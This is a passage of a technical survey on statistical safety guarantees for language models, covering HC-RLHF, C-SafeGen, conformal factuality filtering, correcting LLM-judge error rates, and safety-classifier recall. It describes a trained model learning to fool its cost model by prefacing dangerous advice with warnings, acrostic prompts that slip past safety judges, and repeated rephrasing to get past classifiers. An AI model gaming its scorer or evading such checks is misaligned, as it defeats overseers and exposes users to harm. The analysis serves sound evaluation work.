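The theorem guarantees that the probability of the algorithm returning a model with a true average cost above zero is at most δ, which Chittepu and colleagues set at 10%. The algorithm makes this mistake only if the candidate's true average is above zero while the upper bound U is at or below zero. A valid 90% upper bound falls below the true average at most 10% of the time. "No solution found" counts as safe because the developer can keep using the old model.

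The 10% limit on the chance of passing an unsafe candidate applies to one run of the test. If a candidate fails and the developer trains and tests another, the new test could also pass an unsafe candidate. With ten unsafe candidates, each tested on fresh prompts, the probability that at least one passes could be as high as 65%.

### The cost model scores both the training and the test

The test prompts are new to the candidate, but the cost model that scores its responses also guided its training, so over-optimisation can occur here as it does with reward models. If the cost model gives a low harm score to any dangerous advice that opens with a warning, the candidate can learn in training to add the warning, and its dangerous test responses will get low scores too. More test prompts would tighten the bound on the expected score but would not correct the cost model's error.

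The meaning of a zero cost is also unclear. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which doesn't fix the zero point of the scale, so raising every cost by the same amount could turn a pass into a fail. Safe RLHF added training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, which helps to place zero between them. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so nothing in the cost model's training makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless.

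Applying the guarantee to the deployed system assumes that an average cost below zero means an acceptable amount of harm, even though training selected the responses for low cost. The theorem does not establish this, because it takes the cost model as given.

### An average can hide rare, very harmful responses

Suppose 98% of a model's responses have a cost of −5 and the other 2% a cost of +20. The average cost is 0.98 × (−5) + 0.02 × 20 = −4.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about −4.4, so the model passes easily. It also meets the stricter limit in training, where K is about 1 for a batch of 32 responses, which gives −4.5 + 3.4 = −1.1. The share of responses at +20 could rise to 19%, and the model would still pass the final test more often than not.

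A milder version of this occurred in the actual experiments. Between 1% and 3% of the responses from the models trained with HC-RLHF had costs above zero, so they were harmful by the cost model's standard, but the average cost was still well within the limit.

A developer can easily repair this part of the method by replacing each cost with 1 if it exceeds a chosen limit and 0 if it does not, and requiring the upper bound on the average of these numbers to stay below, say, 0.1%. The test then bounds the share of responses over the limit, but it still relies on the cost model to identify them.

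### The bell curve and the prompt population

The t-test is exact only if the sample mean follows a bell curve. This is a good approximation with thousands of scores in a moderate range, but it fails if a tiny share of responses has enormous harm scores, because most samples will contain none of them. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which works without a bell curve but requires the scores to lie in a known range. If that range is −20 to +20, the inequality adds about 0.7 to the mean harm score with 4,000 prompts, compared with 0.07 for the t-test in the example above. The model in the example would still pass, so the bell curve is the least worrying of the assumptions.

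A change in the prompts is harder to handle. Suppose the 2% of responses at +20 all answer one type of trick question. If the trick becomes popular and such questions grow to 25% of traffic, the average cost rises to +1.25 without any change to the model. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They concede that rare harmful prompts may become common and that users may reword requests to avoid detection, and they leave this to future work.

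### What the experiments showed

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, each time with 1,000 prompts resampled from their data. None of the 30 models had an average cost above zero on a large held-out set. Under the zero-failure bound, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. The trials are good evidence that the pessimistic limit in training works, but they are weak evidence that the safety test would catch a bad candidate, because all 30 candidates passed it. Chittepu and colleagues also used the same cost model for training, testing and the final evaluation, so the trials could not have revealed an error in it.

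A second experiment, on Llama 3.2-3B, tested limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two lowest. Each result comes from a single run, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run is not enough to establish a failure rate.

They also had another language model compare the responses, as a check that does not depend on the cost model. They call this judge GPT-4 in the main text but identify it in an appendix as the smaller GPT-4o mini. On 100 unseen prompts, it rated the response from the HC-RLHF version of Llama less harmful than that from the Safe RLHF version 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two versions were equally harmless, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The comparison is also relative, so HC-RLHF could win even if both versions often gave dangerous answers.

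HC-RLHF still solves a problem with Safe RLHF, which is that a model can meet a limit on its training prompts and miss it on others, and the developer has no built-in way to notice. HC-RLHF checks the limit on new prompts, with a known chance of error, and returns no model when the evidence is too weak. The proof holds however the developer trained the candidate, and it would hold equally well if people, rather than a cost model, scored the test responses.

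### C-SafeGen: certifying with the guard that steers the model

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) ties the certificate even more closely to a learned score. A guard model, which is a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is safe, checks each claim as the language model writes it. If the score is too low, the system deletes the claim and the language model tries again. The paper defines the risk of a finished response as one minus the guard's probability that it is safe, and computes an upper bound on this risk from a set of calibration prompts. It presents the bound as if it applied to a single response, but the inequalities in the proof concern an average.

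Another theorem in the paper shows that, under certain conditions, the system's responses follow the language model's original distribution, restricted to the responses that the guard accepts. Suppose 10% of the original responses are harmful, and the guard is confidently wrong about three in ten of those but right about everything else. The system removes seven of every 100 responses, leaving three harmful ones among the remaining 93. The output is then 3.2% harmful, although the certified risk would be close to zero.

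In tests on two collections of harmful requests, the certified bounds held and C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the six methods compared. However, that risk was measured with the guard's own score, which C-SafeGen also steers by, so it should do well on that measure. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate "heavily depends" on the quality of the classifier, which may be incomplete or biased, and that new kinds of user queries or attacks could compromise safety.

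### Certified Safety Curation: separate numbers for the data and the policy

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify only the training data for simulated robots and measure the trained robot's cost separately. The robots learn to imitate recorded episodes, and an episode is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. The method selects episodes for training and uses 200 labelled ones to certify that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe. If it cannot certify this, it reports the failure and falls back on a cautious selection. Haroon and Fleming do not claim that the certificate bounds the trained robot's cost.

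In Haroon and Fleming's results for a task called Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well inside the 25% limit, but the robot's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even robots that imitated only safe episodes went over budget on three of 20 tasks. The method issued a certificate on only four of the 15 main tasks, though its robots stayed within budget on 12.

They also certify the trained policies directly, by running them and recording whether each episode goes over budget. Pooling the results from all 15 tasks gives a bound of 22.4% on the chance of going over budget, compared with 62.7% for robots that imitate all the recorded episodes. The developer has to train and run a policy before computing this bound, but it applies directly to that policy's chance of going over budget.

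Haroon and Fleming point out a limit that their data certificate shares with HC-RLHF. The guarantee limits the share of all runs that produce a wrong certificate, but not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. On the Ant task, fewer than 1% of the calibration samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. If nearly all of a developer's candidates are unsafe, most of the models that HC-RLHF returns could be unsafe too.

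### Correcting a judge's errors

Haroon and Fleming get the true cost of every episode from their simulator. Careful human judgement is the nearest equivalent for the harm in a chatbot's responses, but it is too expensive to apply to all of them. A developer can have an automated judge label every response as harmful or harmless, have people label some of the same responses, and use the human labels to correct the judge's count of harmful responses. A cost model can serve as the judge if a threshold turns its scores into labels.

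The classical correction needs two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged responses consist of harmful ones that the judge catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

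flagged share = recall · h + (1 − specificity) · (1 − h),

where h is the true share of harmful responses. Solving for h gives

h = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a judge flags 2% of responses, the true rate may be lower or higher:

| Specificity | True rate if recall is 70% | True rate if recall is 40% |
|---|---|---|
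| 99.5% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 98.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 0% | 0% |

When harm is rare, small errors in the specificity have a large effect on the corrected rate of harm. If a judge wrongly flags 5 of 500 harmless responses, the best estimate of its specificity is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97.7% to 99.7%. With a recall of 70%, the true rate of harm could then be anything from zero to 2.4%. The formula can even give negative rates, which are impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films, estimated the specificity on one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

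Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's recall and specificity. Having the judge label more responses removes only part of the uncertainty, and the rest shrinks only with more human labels. The correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met this requirement. It is stricter when harm is rare. At a true rate of 1.4%, their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses must be right about 98.7% of the time.

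### Error rates that change with the responses

The correction itself assumes that the judge's recall and specificity are the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones, although the share of harmful responses may differ. Lee and colleagues regard this assumption as realistic because developers use the same judge and instructions for both sets. Recent audits suggest that the assumption often fails.

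In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety judges on answers to Chinese prompts that disguised a harmful request. Recall, the share of harmful answers caught, ranged from 23% to 64%, and the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 69%. Recall also depended on the disguise. When the prompt asked for an acrostic, in which the first characters of the lines spell out the harmful content, no judge caught more than 14% of the harmful answers. If a developer measured a recall of 64% on other prompts and used it to correct results on acrostics, where recall was 14%, the estimated rate of harmful answers would be too low. With 2% of answers flagged and a specificity of 99%, the estimate would be 1.6% and the true rate 7.7%. Other models supplied most of the reference labels, and experts checked only samples, so the exact percentages are less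 certain than the pattern.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human ratings of 6,642 responses obtained by attacking four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Combining them was not enough to fix this, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. The judges would score better on ordinary traffic, because this sample was unusually hard. Another judge had already flagged every response in it as harmful, which removed easy cases such as plain refusals.

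That selection resembles optimising against a judge. One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 responses to a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them, so it tends to find the judge's false alarms. On one model it appeared to be the most successful attack, but after a correction for false alarms it was the least successful. HC-RLHF's training favours the opposite error, responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless.

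Judges can also overstate harm. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that process speech, reports a human check of a judge's verdicts on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. At these error rates, it would flag about 14.5% of responses from a service in which 1% were unsafe. Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting explicit violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

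### Labelling a random sample of the actual responses

A developer can avoid assuming anything about the judge by drawing the labelled responses at random from the ones in question. Prediction-powered inference then estimates the judge's overall error from the sample and subtracts it:

estimate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose a judge flags 2% of 100,000 responses. People label a random 2,000 of them and find 32 harmful, while the judge flagged 44 of the same 2,000. The judge overstates the rate in this sample by 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 percentage points, and subtracting that from 2% gives an estimate of 1.4%. The developer does not need to know the judge's recall or specificity.

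A poor judge makes this estimate less precise without biasing it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, which gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ · (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If the judge has 70% recall and 99% specificity, and the true rate is 1.4%, the estimate with λ at 1 is hardly more precise than one from the human labels alone. The best value is about 0.5, which reduces the variance by about a third, as if people had labelled 3,000 responses instead of 2,000. This is useful, but most of the precision still comes from the human labels.

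The developer cannot reuse old labels in this way. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of harmful cases differs between the labelled responses and the new ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimator does not, provided the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. A developer with labels from last year's model must therefore assume that they have stayed the same, but labelling a random sample from the current model removes the need for that assumption. The sample must also be large enough. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labelled cases for each of two test conditions, the corrected difference between them could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

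If the prompts change over time, the developer has to keep sampling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose bounds stay valid however often the developer checks them. The bounds remained valid in tests with judges that were biased, that made the same mistakes as one another, or that failed together on about 8% of cases, because their validity depends on the random selection of cases for human labelling and not on the accuracy of the judges.

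This repair would require little change to HC-RLHF. The developer would have people label a random subset of the 4,000 test responses, use the labels to compute an upper bound on the share of responses that are harmful, and return the model only if the bound is low enough. Chittepu and colleagues note that their theorem extends to any valid upper bound on a mean. The guarantee would then cover harm as people judge it, on prompts like those in the test.

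People do not always agree on what is harmful, however. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and, after settling their disagreements by discussion, classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant with the harmful request. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the share would be lower in ordinary use. A developer has to decide whether such responses count as harmful before computing the bound, because when harm is rare, that decision could change the result more than sampling error does.

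## Conformal guarantees on language-model answers

Conformal prediction needs held-out cases with known labels. It suits factual errors because people can often agree on whether an answer is false even when they disagree about whether it is harmful. In conformal factuality, a filter deletes doubtful statements from a language model's answer, and a theorem bounds how often the remaining text contains an error. The bound is a marginal guarantee, which means it holds only on average over questions and calibration samples. If a hospital installs such a system, the bound may not hold for its particular patients, for the single calibration sample it uses, or for the model after the supplier eventually updates it.

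### Filtering an answer claim by claim

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method and tested it on GPT-4. It has five steps.

1. The model answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. One scoring rule that worked well asks the model the same question five more times and counts how many of the new answers support the claim.
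3. For n calibration questions, people label every claim as correct or incorrect. An answer's safe threshold is the lowest cutoff at which all surviving claims are correct, and remain so at any higher cutoff.
4. The developer sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and merges the rest into prose.

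Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 3 is false. The safe threshold is just above 3, so the filter also deletes the true claim with a score of 1.

As in split conformal prediction, if the questions are exchangeable, the new question's own safe threshold is at or below the chosen one with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, every claim that survives filtering is correct. At a level of 90%, a filtered answer therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing no incorrect claims, which is a stricter standard than nine in ten claims being correct.

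Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers by hand for each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of the unfiltered short biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, filtering removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. The filter deleted the date of birth from a biography of a Canadian journalist but kept the newspaper career. It deleted everything about a Colombian high jumper, and the system returned a message to the user saying it was uncertain.

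The theorem assumes that merging neither adds nor drops a claim. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a language model doing the merging may fabricate new claims. A developer can reduce this risk by showing users the list of surviving claims next to the prose.

### How much of the answer survives

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the filter can meet any target by deleting enough claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found many empty answers at strict targets and proposed reporting the error rate among non-empty answers separately. If 90 of every 100 answers count as correct but 30 are empty, only 60 of the 70 non-empty answers are correct, or about 86%.

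Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, measured how many claims were lost from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. At a target of 90%, only 24% of the claims survived on average. Combining four existing scores into a better one raised this to 39%. They also let the developer accept lower reliability to keep more of the text. In this version, the system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and gives each answer a probability of correctness, usually between 50% and 85%. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee preserved nearly all of it.

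Another option is to return several candidate answers and guarantee that at least one is right. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this may be impossible. If the model writes ten candidates per question and all ten are wrong for 15% of questions, no way of choosing among them can include a right answer for 90% of questions.

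### One topic or group of users

An overall rate of 90% can be the average of 99% on half of the questions and 81% on the other half, and it falls if questions like those in the second half become more common.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, produced such a gap with two topics, "Inventions" and "Landmarks". They calibrated one threshold on answers about both topics from Mistral 7B, a small language model. The overall rate met the target, but answers about inventions were correct more often than the target required and answers about landmarks less often. In a larger experiment, they calibrated on eight topics together, with 300 answers per topic and a target of 80%:

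| Model and topic | Correct with one threshold | Correct with the adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% |

At the higher target of 95%, Mistral's answers about landmarks were wrong 9.4% of the time under the single threshold, almost twice the permitted 5%. The adaptive method reduced this to 5.3%.

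The adaptive method uses part of the labelled data to train a small network that predicts, from the wording of a question, how strict the threshold needs to be. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then uses separate data to calibrate a single threshold on the rescaled scores. It does not need the question's topic as an input. Across the eight topics, the average distance from the target fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percentage points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma.

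The total amount of filtering hardly changed. For Mistral, the share of claims deleted rose from 82% to 85% on landmarks and fell from 87% to 83% on inventions. Both methods left an average of fewer than four claims in each of Mistral's answers.

The theorem for the adaptive method still covers only the overall average. The improvement on each topic is an experimental result and depends on how well the network's predictions work for that topic. GPT-4o supplied the correctness labels, and Rubashevskii and colleagues compared only 40 of them with human judgements.

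A developer who needs a guarantee for each group can calibrate a separate threshold for each. Cherian and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups by fitting the threshold as a function of group membership. The developer must list the groups in advance, and the system must be able to recognise them from the prompt and response. The guarantee still holds if the mix of groups changes, as long as the error patterns within each group stay the same. Without further assumptions about the data, an exact guarantee for every individual question would leave the answers practically empty.

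Guarantees for each group require more labelled data and can cause more claims to be deleted. A group with its own threshold needs at least nine labelled answers at a 10% error level, and 99 at 1%. With fewer, the only threshold that meets the guarantee deletes every claim. When Cherian and colleagues grouped biographies by how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, their method kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. In the comparison by Rubashevskii and colleagues, Cherian's method was somewhat too cautious. For Mistral, it missed the 80% target by an average of 1.6 points, nearly always by exceeding it. Separate thresholds for each topic came within 0.3 points of the target.

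### One calibration sample

A developer may use a threshold from an unlucky calibration sample for months. With 100 labelled answers and a 10% error level, the threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 safe thresholds, and the share of future answers that it makes correct varies from one calibration sample to another. If there are no ties, each safe threshold in the sample is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the population, so this share behaves like the 91st smallest of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. It follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. For about 45% of developers, the true share would be below 90%, and for one in 18 it would be below 85%.

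Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that a conformal method calibrated on few cases can fall short of its target. They tested it on images of colon tissue that a model sorts into nine types, with calibration sets of ten images and a target of including the correct type in 90% of predictions. The true rate was below 85% for 19% of the calibration sets, close to the 20% (0.85^10) that theory predicts. They object that the usual guarantee assumes a fresh calibration sample before each round of use, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. They also fear that doctors will read "valid for any sample size" as permission to calibrate on very few cases.

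They draw attention to an existing but less well-known guarantee that is conditional on the calibration set. It has a confidence level of its own, 1 − δ, and a weaker error level α̃. The true rate is at least 1 − α̃ for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration samples, where

δ = P(at most ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ − 1 failures in n trials with failure probability α̃).

With 100 labelled answers and α at 10%, a developer can be 95% confident of a rate of at least 84.8%. To be 95% confident of 90%, the developer can take the 96th safe threshold instead of the 91st. This stricter threshold makes 95% of answers correct on average, so the filter deletes more claims. Larger samples reduce the extra caution:

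| Labelled answers | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance of a true rate below 85% | Average rate needed for 95% confidence in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% | out of reach |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% | 95.0% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.001% | 91.5% |

With fewer than 29 labelled answers, only deleting everything would qualify because, as with the zero-failure bound, 0.9^n first falls below 5% at n = 29. Kladny and colleagues conclude that the conditional guarantee is useful only with very large calibration sets. That may be right for a rare disease, but it seems too pessimistic for chatbots, where 1,000 labelled answers are affordable and require only 1.5 points of extra caution.

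Combining this guarantee with group guarantees requires more labelling and stricter filtering. A developer with 50 groups who wants 95% confidence in all of them at once can require 99.9% confidence in each. With 100 labelled answers per group, the developer has to label 5,000 answers and filter strictly enough that 98% of answers are correct on average.

### A changed model or setting

All these guarantees also assume that the deployed system is the one the developer calibrated. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested the effect of changing two settings for running the model while keeping the trained model and the questions the same. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs.

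A lower temperature can invalidate a threshold without changing the model's ranking of the answers. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model gives the right one a probability of 20%, and the calibrated threshold keeps any answer with at least 10%. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 1:4 to 1:16, so the right answer's probability falls to about 6% and the system drops it.

The audit covered eight small language models, four collections of multiple-choice or classification questions, and 12 settings, made up of three levels of precision and four temperatures. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated conformal prediction sets for 90% under each setting and deployed them under others. The table gives averages over the eight models when the deployed version used four-bit numbers and the lowest temperature:

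| Questions | Same setting | Average of the other 11 settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth collection, which tests mobile phone commands, the average effect was small. Conformal coverage could also rise under mismatched calibration, as it did for one model on DBpedia-14, where it averaged 94.6%. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that would let a developer predict the damage.

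A guarantee survives a change of setting only if the developer planned for the change:

- If the deployed setting is fixed and known, calibrating under it gives the ordinary guarantee.
- If deployment mixes several settings in stable proportions, calibrating on the same mixture gives a guarantee for the average, but not for any one setting. On MMLU-Pro, conformal coverage at the low temperature was only 68.6% with this method.
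- If any of the 12 settings might be in use, the developer can calibrate under each of them and keep the most cautious threshold. The guarantee then holds for every setting on the list.

The most cautious threshold restored conformal coverage in nearly all cases. On MMLU-Pro, it increased the average set size from 7.1 to 7.5 answers, out of at most ten. The increase is small partly because a low temperature already requires a cautious threshold. At higher temperatures, where probabilities are more even, the same threshold should admit many more wrong answers. On DBpedia-14, one model's average set size grew from 3.5 to 6.0 topics, out of 14. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried inferring the likely settings from the model's output, but this usually produced even larger sets.

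Chen and colleagues tested claim filtering, which this audit did not. When they applied a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's answers to answers from smaller open models, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially at strict targets and on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

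A conformal guarantee therefore stops applying when the model or its settings change, just as the agent certificates of Bhardwaj and colleagues do. Renewing it takes little work for multiple-choice questions, because the right answers stay the same and the developer only has to run the model again. In claim filtering, a new model produces new claims that someone has to label. Replacing the model that splits the answers or scores the claims also requires a new calibration.

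### What counts as correct

The guarantee applies to correctness as the labels define it. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into "Factual", "Subjective", "Unverifiable" and "False", and counted the first two as correct. In their theory, a claim is correct if a chosen reference implies it. If that reference is a Wikipedia page, a true claim the page omits counts as an error, and a false claim it repeats counts as correct.

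In the medical experiment by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 classified each claim by whether a reference answer supported it. Physicians wrote some of the reference answers, and a language model wrote others. A 90% rate means that, by GPT-3.5's classification, nine in ten filtered answers agree with the reference. A doctor might still reject some of those answers, and any errors in GPT-3.5's classifications carry over to the guarantee.

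When an answer involves reasoning, the filter can also keep a conclusion while deleting the step that justifies it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by keeping claims together with the ones they depend on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this method relies on dependencies that may not be known in practice.

A true answer can also be dangerous to act on. Suppose a model recommends ibuprofen for a sprained ankle and adds that people with kidney disease should avoid it. If the warning has a low confidence score, the filter deletes it. The remaining answer is true and well supported, but it is more dangerous than the original for a patient with kidney disease.

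Cherian and colleagues extend their method from false claims to other kinds of loss, such as toxic content. The extension requires that deleting a claim never increases the loss and that an empty answer has no loss. Toxic content meets both conditions. Harm from omissions does not, because deleting a warning can increase the loss, and in an emergency an empty answer can itself be harmful.

### From correct answers to the cost of decisions

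Even with perfect labels, the guarantee limits how often an answer is wrong but not how much the errors cost. The average cost of acting on the answers is

average cost = cost from correct answers + error rate · average cost of an error,

with the first term averaged over all answers. The guarantee bounds only the error rate. If 10% of answers are wrong and each error costs $10, errors cost an average of $1 per answer. If one error in 100 costs $100,000, they cost at least $100 per answer, with the same conformal guarantee. Errors may also be concentrated where they are most expensive, for instance on rare diseases about which the model knows little.

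A user given a prediction set must still choose one answer from it. If a set of seven exam answers contains the right one 90% of the time, someone who picks from it at random will be right only about one time in eight.

A developer can bound the average cost directly by using the cost as the loss in conformal risk control, if the cost has a known maximum and a more cautious filter never raises the cost. This requires a larger calibration sample. With a maximum of $100,000 and a target average of $10 per answer, the target is one ten-thousandth of the maximum, so the method needs at least 9,999 labelled cases, even if none of them shows any cost.

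Another approach is to choose a decision rule that limits how much a wrong prediction can worsen the result. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such rules for tasks like scheduling and managing computer memory. A rule is robust if the quantity being minimized, such as time or money, stays within a fixed multiple of its lowest possible value, however wrong the prediction is. For example, a skier who does not know how long the season will last can rent skis until the total rent would exceed the purchase price and then buy, and will never spend more than about twice the minimum. A robust rule can also use a forecast to some extent and still keep such a limit. Zhao and colleagues note that a language model can supply the prediction, but that guaranteeing a limit then requires a new model of the problem and a new proof.

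## The recall of a safety classifier and the harm a service lets through

Companies that run chatbots usually supplement the language model's own refusals with a safety classifier, a separate model that screens each message and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compares such classifiers by average recall, the share of harmful test examples they catch, and separately charts how often they block harmless content. The classifier is only part of the protection. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring alongside filtering the training data, further training of the model, controlling access, and testing before release.

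Recall is the certified quantity, and the target quantity is the harm that people do with the service's answers. A company cannot learn from a recall test how many harmful messages will arrive, how often the same person will try again, or what the language model will do with a message that gets through. The test covers only the kinds of harm in its test set.

### One day of messages

Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which is the share of harmless messages it blocks.

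| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | about 50,000 |
| Let through | 50 | about 9,949,000 |

More than 98% of the messages the classifier blocks are harmless. Spending one minute checking each blocked message would take more than 100 employees working eight-hour days. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 harmless test messages with no false alarms.

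This problem does not show up on test sets because harmful messages make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. Many testers report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. With the same error rates, the classifier in the example has an F1 score of 97% on a test set that is half harmful but about 4% on the service's own traffic.

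The false-positive rate depends on which harmless messages the tester chose. A classifier is more likely to block a harmless message that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about the dose at which a painkiller becomes dangerous. Such messages are rare in ordinary traffic, but nurses, novelists and security engineers send a lot of them.

The 50 harmful messages that get through are also an estimate. If the 95% recall comes from a test with 200 harmful messages and 10 misses, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%, or 24 to 90 messages a day. A change in the volume of harmful messages can matter more than this uncertainty. If the volume rises tenfold after a news event, 500 harmful messages get through each day at the same recall.

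### Repeated attempts

A user can rephrase a blocked request and send it again. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − recall^k.

| Recall | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

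To keep the chance of a miss below 1% over 50 harmful attempts, the classifier would need a recall of about 99.98%. To show that it had this recall, a tester would need to run 15,000 harmful messages through it without a miss.

Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks a message today will usually block the identical message tomorrow. Suppose that 90% of people with harmful aims never get anything past the classifier, while the other 10% succeed on one attempt in ten. The average miss rate is still 1%, but the chance that a person gets at least one of 50 messages through is about 10%, compared with 39% if attempts were independent. For a fixed average, differences in miss rate between people always lower that chance, because 1 − (1 − p)^50 flattens out as the miss rate p rises.

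However, clustering does not lower the total number of harmful messages that get through, and it makes some harms more likely. If a person needs five answers to do damage, the chance of getting at least five from 50 attempts is about 0.015% under independence and 5.7% in the clustered case. Whether clustering reduces the risk therefore depends on how many answers the harm requires.

People also learn from refusals. If the miss rate rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 5% on the fiftieth, the chance that at least one of the fifty attempts gets through is 78%.

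Account bans work by cutting the number of attempts. With a recall of 99% and a ban after five blocked messages, a person has a 4.9% chance of getting something through before losing the account. Someone who can open ten accounts has a 39% chance, so the value of the ban depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Bans also affect innocent users. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a person who sends 1,000 harmless messages a year triggers five false alarms on average, and a lifetime limit of five would ban more than half of such people within the year. A limit of five in one day would almost never ban them if false alarms were independent, but false alarms probably cluster too, since someone like a toxicologist asks many questions about poison.

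### From a missed message to a harmful answer

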